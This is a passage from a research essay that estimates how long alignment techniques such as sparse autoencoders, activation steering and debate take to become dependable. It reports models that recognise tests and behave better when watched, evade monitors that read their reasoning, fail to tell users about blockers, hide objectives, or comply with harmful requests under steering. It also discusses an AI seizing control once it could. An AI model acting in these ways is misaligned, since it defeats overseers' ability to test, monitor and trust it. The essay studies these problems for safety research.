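The first term makes the approximation accurate, and the second keeps most features at zero. Suppose the activations are (1.2, 1.6) and the available directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder could reproduce the activations exactly with 1.2 of the first direction and 1.6 of the second, or with 2 of the third. The penalty is 2.8λ for the pair and 2λ for the single feature, so training favours the single feature. This doesn't establish whether the network itself treats that direction as one concept.

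Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues applied the method to language models in September 2023, and Anthropic published similar results a month later. By May 2024, Anthropic had extracted up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers held that feature at a high value, the model described itself as the bridge.

In March 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues reported a more practical test in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to exploit the flaws of reward models and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, with tools that included sparse autoencoders. The fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. The successful teams could also use other methods, such as searching the training data, so the autoencoders account for only part of their success.

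Sparse autoencoders did poorly in direct comparisons with simpler tools. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used a model's activations to classify text in 113 datasets. Adding autoencoder features gave no consistent advantage over standard classifiers, even with scarce or mislabelled data. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that a simple classifier on the raw activations detected harmful requests better than autoencoders did, and the team made autoencoders a lower priority.

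The features also depend on chance. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same model and data with different random seeds. In one example with about 131,000 features, only 30% appeared with both seeds. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found that autoencoders can even produce interpretable-looking features from a transformer with random parameters, which has learned nothing. The fact that a feature looks meaningful is therefore weak evidence that the model uses it.

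After these results, the field's priorities changed. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from December 2025, describes how the DeepMind team moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks towards problems where it could measure progress. Lindsey's update reports a similar shift at Anthropic, towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

Researchers haven't abandoned autoencoders. In June, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) presented a new version of them and still called them a valuable tool. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June* recommends a newer tool, NLAs, which builds on evidence that models can report on their own internals. It considers NLAs good enough to suggest hypotheses in audits before release, as long as auditors check the hypotheses independently.

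The theory behind autoencoders is also in dispute. *David Africa's Shortform* (2026) summarises an essay by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who helped popularise the idea of superposition but now argues that networks mostly don't use it. In one model with 32 billion parameters, about 90% of units seemed to have one main function, and autoencoders mostly found copies of existing units. If Cammarata is right, researchers may be able to study the units directly, but his claim is still a working hypothesis.

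### Activation steering

Steering changes a model's activations while it runs. To make a model more honest, for instance, researchers can record its activations h on honest and dishonest answers and calculate

v = average h for honest answers − average h for dishonest answers

They then add αv to h when the model is in use, where α sets the strength. This needs no training, and they can switch it off at any time.

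In May 2022, Subramani, Suresh and Peters described an early version of activation steering, which changes a model's internal activations while it generates text. A year later, *Inference-Time Intervention*, by Li, Patel and colleagues, applied a related method to Alpaca, a small chat model. Alpaca's share of truthful answers on a test of common misconceptions rose from 32.5% to 65.1%.

A steering vector can work on average and still fail on many questions. Suppose one raises a model's honesty score by 2 on 60% of questions and lowers it by 1 on the rest. The average score rises by 0.8, but the model becomes less honest on four questions out of ten. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin et al., 2024) examined individual questions and found this pattern in real models. For some behaviours, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost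 half of the questions.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) built steering vectors from seven types of prompt. Vectors from all seven types had the intended effect on average, but often had the opposite effect on individual examples. Steering worked better when the differences between paired examples pointed in similar directions, so users can check for this before relying on a vector. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* included a study on predicting which features will steer a model.

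Steering may also work less well than written instructions. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) scored several ways of making a model write about a given concept, on a scale from 0 to 2. Written instructions scored about 0.9, while steering with differences in average activations or with autoencoder features scored about 0.2. *The Rogue Scalpel* (Korznikov and colleagues, 2025) also reports that steering with even a random vector can make a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse.

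Steering has been more useful for testing models than for controlling them, because an auditor can learn something from a tool that works only on average, but keeping a model safe requires one that works nearly every time. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that the rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests unexpectedly fell to 0% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, explains that the model had become much better at recognising tests. When Lindsey's team used steering to suppress the model's internal signs of this recognition, some of the bad behaviour came back.

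### Debate

Debate is meant for questions that people can't answer themselves. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (May 2018). Two models argue for different answers, a person or weaker model picks the winner, and both debaters are trained to win. The hope is that lies are easier to expose than to defend.

Chess shows why debate might work. If players have 30 possible moves each turn, there are about 590 trillion ways to play the next ten moves, far too many for a judge to examine. But if one model claims that a move wins and the other picks the best replies against it, the judge only has to follow one line of ten moves. Irving and colleagues proved that, with perfect debaters, a judge with limited time could settle a very large class of problems this way. In a small experiment on recognizing handwritten digits, a judge program that saw only six pixels was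 right 59.4% of the time, rising to 88.9% when two debaters chose the pixels.

Real debaters aren't perfect, so a dishonest one can make an argument so long that nobody can find the error. An honest model that can only guess which of 1,000 steps is wrong has a 0.1% chance of challenging that step. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) proposed new debate rules to deal with this and proved that the rules work under certain assumptions.

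Convincing trials of debate with language models came almost six years after it was proposed. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (February 2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues asked judges questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Debate raised accuracy from 48% to 76% for model judges and from 60% to 88% for human judges.

These judges lacked information, but in the hardest alignment problems the judge lacks the ability to evaluate the answers. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind (July 2024) tested weak model judges on a wider range of tasks. Debate always beat consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer that may be wrong. But it clearly beat having the judge answer alone only when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. On other tasks, such as mathematics, the results were mixed.

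Most of these trials used models that hadn't been trained to debate, although that training is central to the proposal. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) did train models to win debates, and their judge became about 4 percentage points more accurate. The gain was small, but training for consultancy gave no such improvement. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had people judge disputed claims about COVID-19, and they were about 10% more accurate when AI advisers debated than when they had a single adviser. Debate helped people with mainstream views more than it helped sceptics.

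### What developers found at release

Large developers combine several of these techniques, so their pre-release tests give some idea of the overall result. In September 2026, OpenAI updated its report on the abilities and risks of GPT-6 Astra. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) now warns that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

Later that month, the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of concerns researchers raised during internal testing, as CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports. The researchers caught this problem before the public did, unlike GPT-4o's flattery.

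GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. But in two tests, it more often failed to tell users when something, such as a missing file, had blocked its work.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) also found that the model showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that, in some tests, the model was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The lower rate of improper actions could therefore mean that the model behaves better or is better at spotting a test.

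Reading a model's reasoning may become less helpful too. Lindsey notes that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without writing its reasoning down. This makes tools for reading activations more important, although existing ones are unreliable.

### Milestones by December 2026

The table lists training on ethical advice separately because Kutasov and colleagues tested it separately from constitutional AI. Times in brackets are measured from each technique's introduction.

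| Technique | Introduction | Working demonstration | Independent reproduction | Dependable default | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI | December 2022 | At once | Partial, by April 2025 (2 yr 4 mo) | Not yet (4 yr) | Open |
| Deliberative alignment | December 2024 | At once | By April 2025, on a lenient reading (4 mo) | Not yet (2 yr) | Open |
| Training on ethical advice | May 2026 | At once | Open | Not yet (7 mo) | Partial |
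| Sparse autoencoders | September 2023 | March 2025 (1 yr 6 mo) | October 2023 (1 mo) | Not yet (3 yr 3 mo) | Disputed |
| Activation steering | May 2022 | June 2023 (1 yr 1 mo) | By July 2024 (2 yr 2 mo) | Not yet (4 yr 7 mo) | Partial |
| Debate | May 2018 | February 2024 (5 yr 9 mo) | By July 2024 (6 yr 2 mo) | Not yet (8 yr 7 mo) | Partial |

Several of these dates are debatable. Sparse autoencoders were reproduced before they had a working demonstration because two teams found interpretable features almost simultaneously, before anyone had used them for much. Debate would have a working demonstration in 2018 if the experiment with digits counted as valuable. Counting deliberative alignment as reproduced is lenient because the outside team used its own data and tested for harmful answers, not covert actions.

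Constitutional AI and deliberative alignment come closest to being dependable defaults, since large companies have used them in released models. Both training methods seem to work well enough for regular use, at least in large models. It is still unclear whether the resulting models behave well in untested situations, and this is harder to establish when a model can detect that it is being tested.

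## How much serial time should a new alignment technique be allowed?

On middling assumptions, an alignment technique introduced in December 2026 would take about two years to become reliable. The same calculation gives five months if the technique resembles the fastest of the six methods, and five years if it resembles the slowest. Developers now release new models every couple of months, so even two years would span many generations of AI.

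### Yudkowsky's proposition

The best-known estimate of this kind is for a whole AI project, and comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's article *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* (2017), on the website Arbital. Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compares two projects with the same ideas about AI capabilities and similar computing power. One cuts every possible corner and builds a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, without aligning it. The other builds an aligned AI, hurrying where it can but staying careful enough to have more than a 25% chance of success.

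Yudkowsky's proposition is that the careful project will need at least 50% more serial time, or two years more, whichever is less. If the corner-cutting project takes T years, the careful one takes at least

T + min(T/2, 2)

For a three-year project, half of T is 18 months, so the careful version takes at least four and a half years. For a six-year project, half of T is three years, so the two-year limit applies and the careful version takes at least eight years. For a four-year project, both rules add two years.

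The extra time would go into monitoring tools, longer tests and waiting for people to approve each change. Yudkowsky also expects developers to underestimate this extra time. He recalls an experiment in which students' ordinary forecasts for their work were no different from their best-case forecasts, and the work usually went slightly worse than their worst-case forecasts.

Soares gives examples in *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead*, a list from July 2017. In one, developers want an alarm that goes off when their system is considering something dangerous, but its internal workings are too tangled for a program to classify, so they have to redesign the system. Soares later called the list narrow and suggested that the real trouble would be more basic, such as developers seeing that a model intended harm and having no idea how to change it.

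Soares also warns that developers who keep removing symptoms will eventually stop seeing warning signs without having fixed the cause. Kutasov's experiments at Anthropic showed a mild version of this, when training on dilemmas similar to the test raised the test score but improved little else.

### Space probes and secure software

Yudkowsky supports the 50% figure with analogies. For example, nobody can repair a space probe after launch, so engineers have to check it unusually thoroughly. Most of the analogies rest on guesses, but there is some data on space probes.

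The Aerospace Corporation (2008), a US research organisation, compared ten missions to other planets with 56 missions in Earth orbit.

| | Planetary missions | Earth-orbiting missions |
|---|---|---|
| Average schedule overrun | 3.9% | 38.3% |
| Fully successful | 30% | 84% |
| Partly successful | 40% | 7% |
| Catastrophic failure | 30% | 9% |

The planetary missions had less development time, because a probe can leave for another planet only during certain launch windows. They also failed more often. Dr. Dobb's' *Failure Analysis* describes the same problem in two Mars missions that NASA lost in 1999. Managers had fixed the schedule, cost, scientific goals and launch vehicle, so only the risk could vary.

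This is compatible with Yudkowsky's proposition, which is about the time a project needs rather than the time it gets. But ten missions are a small sample, and planetary missions are harder in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much extra time would have prevented the failures.

Mars Express is a closer match. The European Space Agency built it in four years instead of the usual six, according to The Space Review. The usual schedule is two years, or 50%, longer, which matches Yudkowsky's figure. The orbiter still reached Mars in 2003 and worked for many years, but the small lander it carried never made contact. NASA also built two Mars rovers very quickly in the same period, and an Aerospace Corporation analyst thought it had funded them adequately, so money may make up for some of the lost time.

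Experts disagree about how much harm haste did at NASA, which built smaller and cheaper probes from 1992 to 1999 under its "faster, better, cheaper" policy. Smart, Fryer and Born (2001), in *Exploring the Limits of “Faster, Better, Cheaper” With Mission Cost Risk Assessment*, report that experience at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center didn't match the findings of an earlier study that strongly criticized the policy. Dillon and Madsen (2015), in *Faster-Better-Cheaper Projects*, ask whether NASA overreacted to the 1999 losses, since many of the early missions had met their goals at much lower cost.

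The software analogy is weaker. Yudkowsky guesses that the developers of OpenBSD, an operating system designed for security, spent far more than 50% extra time on each function. But OpenBSD is deliberately smaller than large Linux systems. If each function took 2.5 times as long and there were 40% as many, the total work would be the same. OpenBSD's developers can also repair a flaw after release, which may not be possible with a superintelligence.

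### The delay for a project and the delay for a technique

Yudkowsky's figure is the extra time for a whole project, which may be very different from the time one technique takes to mature. Suppose a technique needs the six methods' median of five and a half years, and a project that cuts corners would take two years.

| When somebody introduces the technique | Extra wait at the end of the project |
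|---|---|
| Four years before the project starts | None |
| Three years before | 6 months |
| On the day it starts | 3 years 6 months |

The same technique can therefore add no time to the project or more than double its length. A project that uses only mature techniques could still spend two years testing the finished system.

Starting early isn't always possible, because there may be nothing useful to apply some techniques to until a sufficiently capable model exists. A commenter on Soares's *a note about differential technological development* points out that researchers can't interpret the patterns that small image networks learn from handwritten digits, but can mostly interpret those in larger networks trained on ImageNet.

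### Why alignment may take longer than the record

Alignment has no agreed score, and researchers often disagree about what a result means. GAN researchers could compare their variants once they had a measure such as FID. *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023), by Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher and an optimist, describes an example of such disagreement. Some researchers worried that self-reinforcing patterns could take over a training process, and one of them built a small example with 16 dimensions in which this happened. About two and a half years later, somebody tried it with 1,000 dimensions and got very different results, but people still disagreed about what to conclude.

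More researchers could have run the second experiment sooner, but they wouldn't necessarily have agreed about it. Soares expects governments to have the same trouble. If one developer reports that its model rarely uses bad language and another that its model can't yet deceive people, officials may be unable to tell whether either has solved anything.

Failures can also stay hidden when a model recognises that it is being tested, as GPT-6.2 Astra increasingly seems to do. Suppose a model passes 50 tests, but behaves well in 40 of them because it recognises them as tests. Only the other ten are informative, and the developers usually won't know which ten they are. The model's failure rate in ordinary use could then be as high as 26%, rather than the 6% maximum that 50 passes would normally imply.

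The most serious difficulty is that a technique may have to work on its first high-stakes use, as Soares argues in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023). Suppose a country tests whether Bob would make a good dictator by first letting him play dictator of a small town. Bob knows that the townspeople can still remove him, so his good behaviour is weak evidence of what he would do with an army. Similarly, an AI that could take control for the first time would have options it never had in the laboratory. Researchers would need a theory to predict its behaviour from laboratory results, and they couldn't fully test that theory beforehand.

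Even a very successful theory can fail under new conditions. Newton's mechanics made excellent predictions for centuries, but an engineer who used it to send cargo to distant planets at nearly the speed of light would miss. The only warnings were small anomalies, such as a slight error in the predicted orbit of Mercury.

First versions of new technology also tend to work badly. AI Impacts' *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* gives several examples. The first transatlantic telegraph cable took a day to send a message about two tweets long, and it failed completely after three weeks. The first transatlantic flight crash-landed in Ireland. These were still useful achievements, because people could learn from the failures and try again.

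Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work on RLHF, agrees in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that alignment has to work on the first critical try. But he thinks researchers can learn before then by building small models that fail in the same ways, including models that deliberately look better behaved than they are. He also doesn't expect a sudden jump from weak AI to very strong AI. Developers could keep training a system as it gradually became more capable, so each step into new conditions would be small.

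This is a strong reply. Wortsman's work on small transformers partly supports it, although that work covered only failures researchers already knew about. Christiano also concedes that companies can probably sell valuable AI products without solving alignment, so nothing will force them to do the research in time.

The historical record looks optimistic under the first-attempt argument, because people found most of the faults in the six methods by using them, seeing them fail and repairing them. If the first serious failure of an alignment technique is irreversible, researchers have to find the last faults some other way, and none of the six histories includes an example of this.

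### Why it may take less time

Researchers can use existing software to train and test models with new alignment techniques, and many of these techniques change only one part of a familiar process. Constitutional AI, for example, replaces some human labels in RLHF, and training on ethical advice changes only the data. Such techniques may mature as quickly as GRPO, which took twenty months to become reliable for mathematics. Brooks observes that once a technology works solidly in the laboratory, major tweaks to the same idea may arrive every six months or so.

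Pope expects existing alignment techniques to keep working as AI improves. For instance, RLHF should still apply to a network with a new design, perhaps after some ordinary engineering. Pope also considers machine learning much more forgiving than rocket science. A rocket may explode if its fuel tank is twice as large, but developers can usually double the size of a model without trouble.

The word "usually" is important here because PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, almost stopped working on one simulated robot when Henderson and colleagues gave it a larger network. Pope's description fits ordinary supervised training better than reinforcement learning, which many alignment techniques use.

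Pope also criticises Yudkowsky's judgement about how hard machine learning is. In a debate with Christiano, Yudkowsky doubted that six months of extra serial work would be enough to get a complicated alignment scheme working, and assumed that GANs hadn't worked on the first try. But Ian Goodfellow, who invented GANs, got the first one working in less than 24 hours.

Pope is right about when GANs were first shown to work, but Yudkowsky is closer to the truth about when they became a dependable default, which took at least five and a half years. For a technique that must work on its first critical use, the time it takes to become dependable matters more. The fastest of the six methods took about a year.

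In that debate, Christiano argued that a long period of debugging is acceptable if it can happen while AI is still improving. He compared alignment to a cryptography library, which is hard to get right at first but can then use larger security settings as computers get faster. If alignment works like this, a technique needs years of debugging only once. Transformers have fit this pattern less well, because new faults kept appearing as the models got larger.

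Deploying a model also gives developers quick feedback, as it did with GPT-4o's flattery. This shortens each round of debugging for failures that users can see, but it doesn't help with failures that a model conceals.

Finally, a technique may not need to be nearly perfect. Pope argues that a method that works 99% of the time is close to a full solution, because developers can combine several training runs and look for cases where the resulting models disagree. Pope also argues that, unless a serious failure has already produced a hostile AI, training has no equivalent of the attackers in computer security, who soon adapt to a defence that stops 99% of attacks.

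Combining weak methods could save a lot of time. Suppose three checks each miss 10% of failures. If their misses are independent, only 0.1% of failures get past all three. At the usual 95% confidence level, researchers can show that a check misses fewer than 10% of failures if it catches 29 in a row, but showing that it misses fewer than 0.1% takes nearly 3,000.

The reduction in trials depends on the checks being independent. If 5% of failures get past every check, for instance because the model recognises all of them as tests, the combination will miss at least 5% of failures. To rule this out, researchers would have to test the whole combination, which again takes nearly 3,000 trials.

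### A forecast for a technique introduced today

A simple formula can combine the historical record with these adjustments:

time = D × (S/r + (1 − S)/n) × v

D is the delay for a similar past method, and S is the share of that delay that was serial. Serial work now goes r times as fast, and parallel work gets n times as much effort. The factor v allows for the extra difficulty of judging how a model behaves.

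The middle estimate uses these values:

- D is 66 months, the pooled median of five and a half years.
- S is 40%, slightly below the 44% upper limit for RLHF.
- r is 2, in line with METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast as before. This may be generous for a single technique.
- n is 10, which is a guess.
- v is 1.5, because RLHF's wait for dependable behaviour is already almost 1.5 times as long as its wait for dependable training.

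The term in brackets is 0.4/2 + 0.6/10 = 0.26. The technique therefore takes 66 × 0.26 × 1.5 months, or about 26 months. The next table changes one value at a time.

| Assumption | Values tried | Time to a dependable default |
|---|---|---|
| Delay of a similar past method (D) | 1 year to 13 years | 5 to 61 months |
| Difficulty of judging behaviour (v) | 1 to 3 | 17 to 51 months |
| Speed-up of serial work (r) | 5 to 1 | 14 to 46 months |
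| Serial share (S) | 20% to 70% | 18 to 38 months |

The estimate depends most on which past method it starts from. A small change to known training could reasonably start from GRPO's 20 months, which gives about 8 months. A new kind of method, such as debate between models, should start from the median or higher.

The formula also assumes that AI and extra staff speed up the judging of behaviour as much as everything else. If people have to judge behaviour at the old pace, that adds 33 months to the 17 months of other work, for a total of 50. Whether AI can help judge behaviour may therefore matter more than how fast it can run experiments.

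It isn't safe to assume that a new technique will take between five and 61 months to become reliable. Even if the technique is exchangeable with the six famous methods, there is only about a five in seven chance that its time will fall between the fastest and slowest of theirs. The forecast also leaves out techniques that never become reliable, which are probably the majority.

### Model releases and automated research

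OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 and released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 about two months apart in 2025. At one release every two months, a developer would release 13 models during the 26 months the technique needs.

Many releases are small updates, and each gives researchers another chance to test the technique. But if METR's doubling time of 3.6 months held for all 26 months, the length of task the best public models can complete would grow about 150-fold, from 27 hours to roughly two years of full-time work. Researchers would then have debugged the technique mostly on systems much weaker than the one it finally had to control.

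Forecasts of automated research leave even less time. Mowshowitz's summary of METR's work at Anthropic raises the possibility of recursive self-improvement in 2027, with AI systems building better AI systems. Under the middle assumptions, a new technique would be ready by the end of 2027, about 13 months from now, only if a similar past method took 33 months or less to become reliable. Two of the six methods, batch normalization and small transformers, were that fast, so the chance is about one in three.

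Christiano expects AI to help before it becomes catastrophically dangerous. He argues that by the time AI can double the pace of AI research in general, it should also be able to speed up alignment research greatly. That speedup would shorten the wait in months, but not necessarily in model generations. If AI halves the technique's 26 months to 13 and also halves the gap between releases to one month, the developer still releases 13 models before the technique is dependable.

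A new alignment technique gains time only if alignment research speeds up more than other AI research. Soares expects capabilities research to speed up more, because researchers who study how an AI works tend to learn how to make it more capable before they learn how to align it. Current agents also do best on tasks with a clear score, which are more common in capabilities research. Developers can still gain time by holding a model back, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, but another release followed Astra's within two months.
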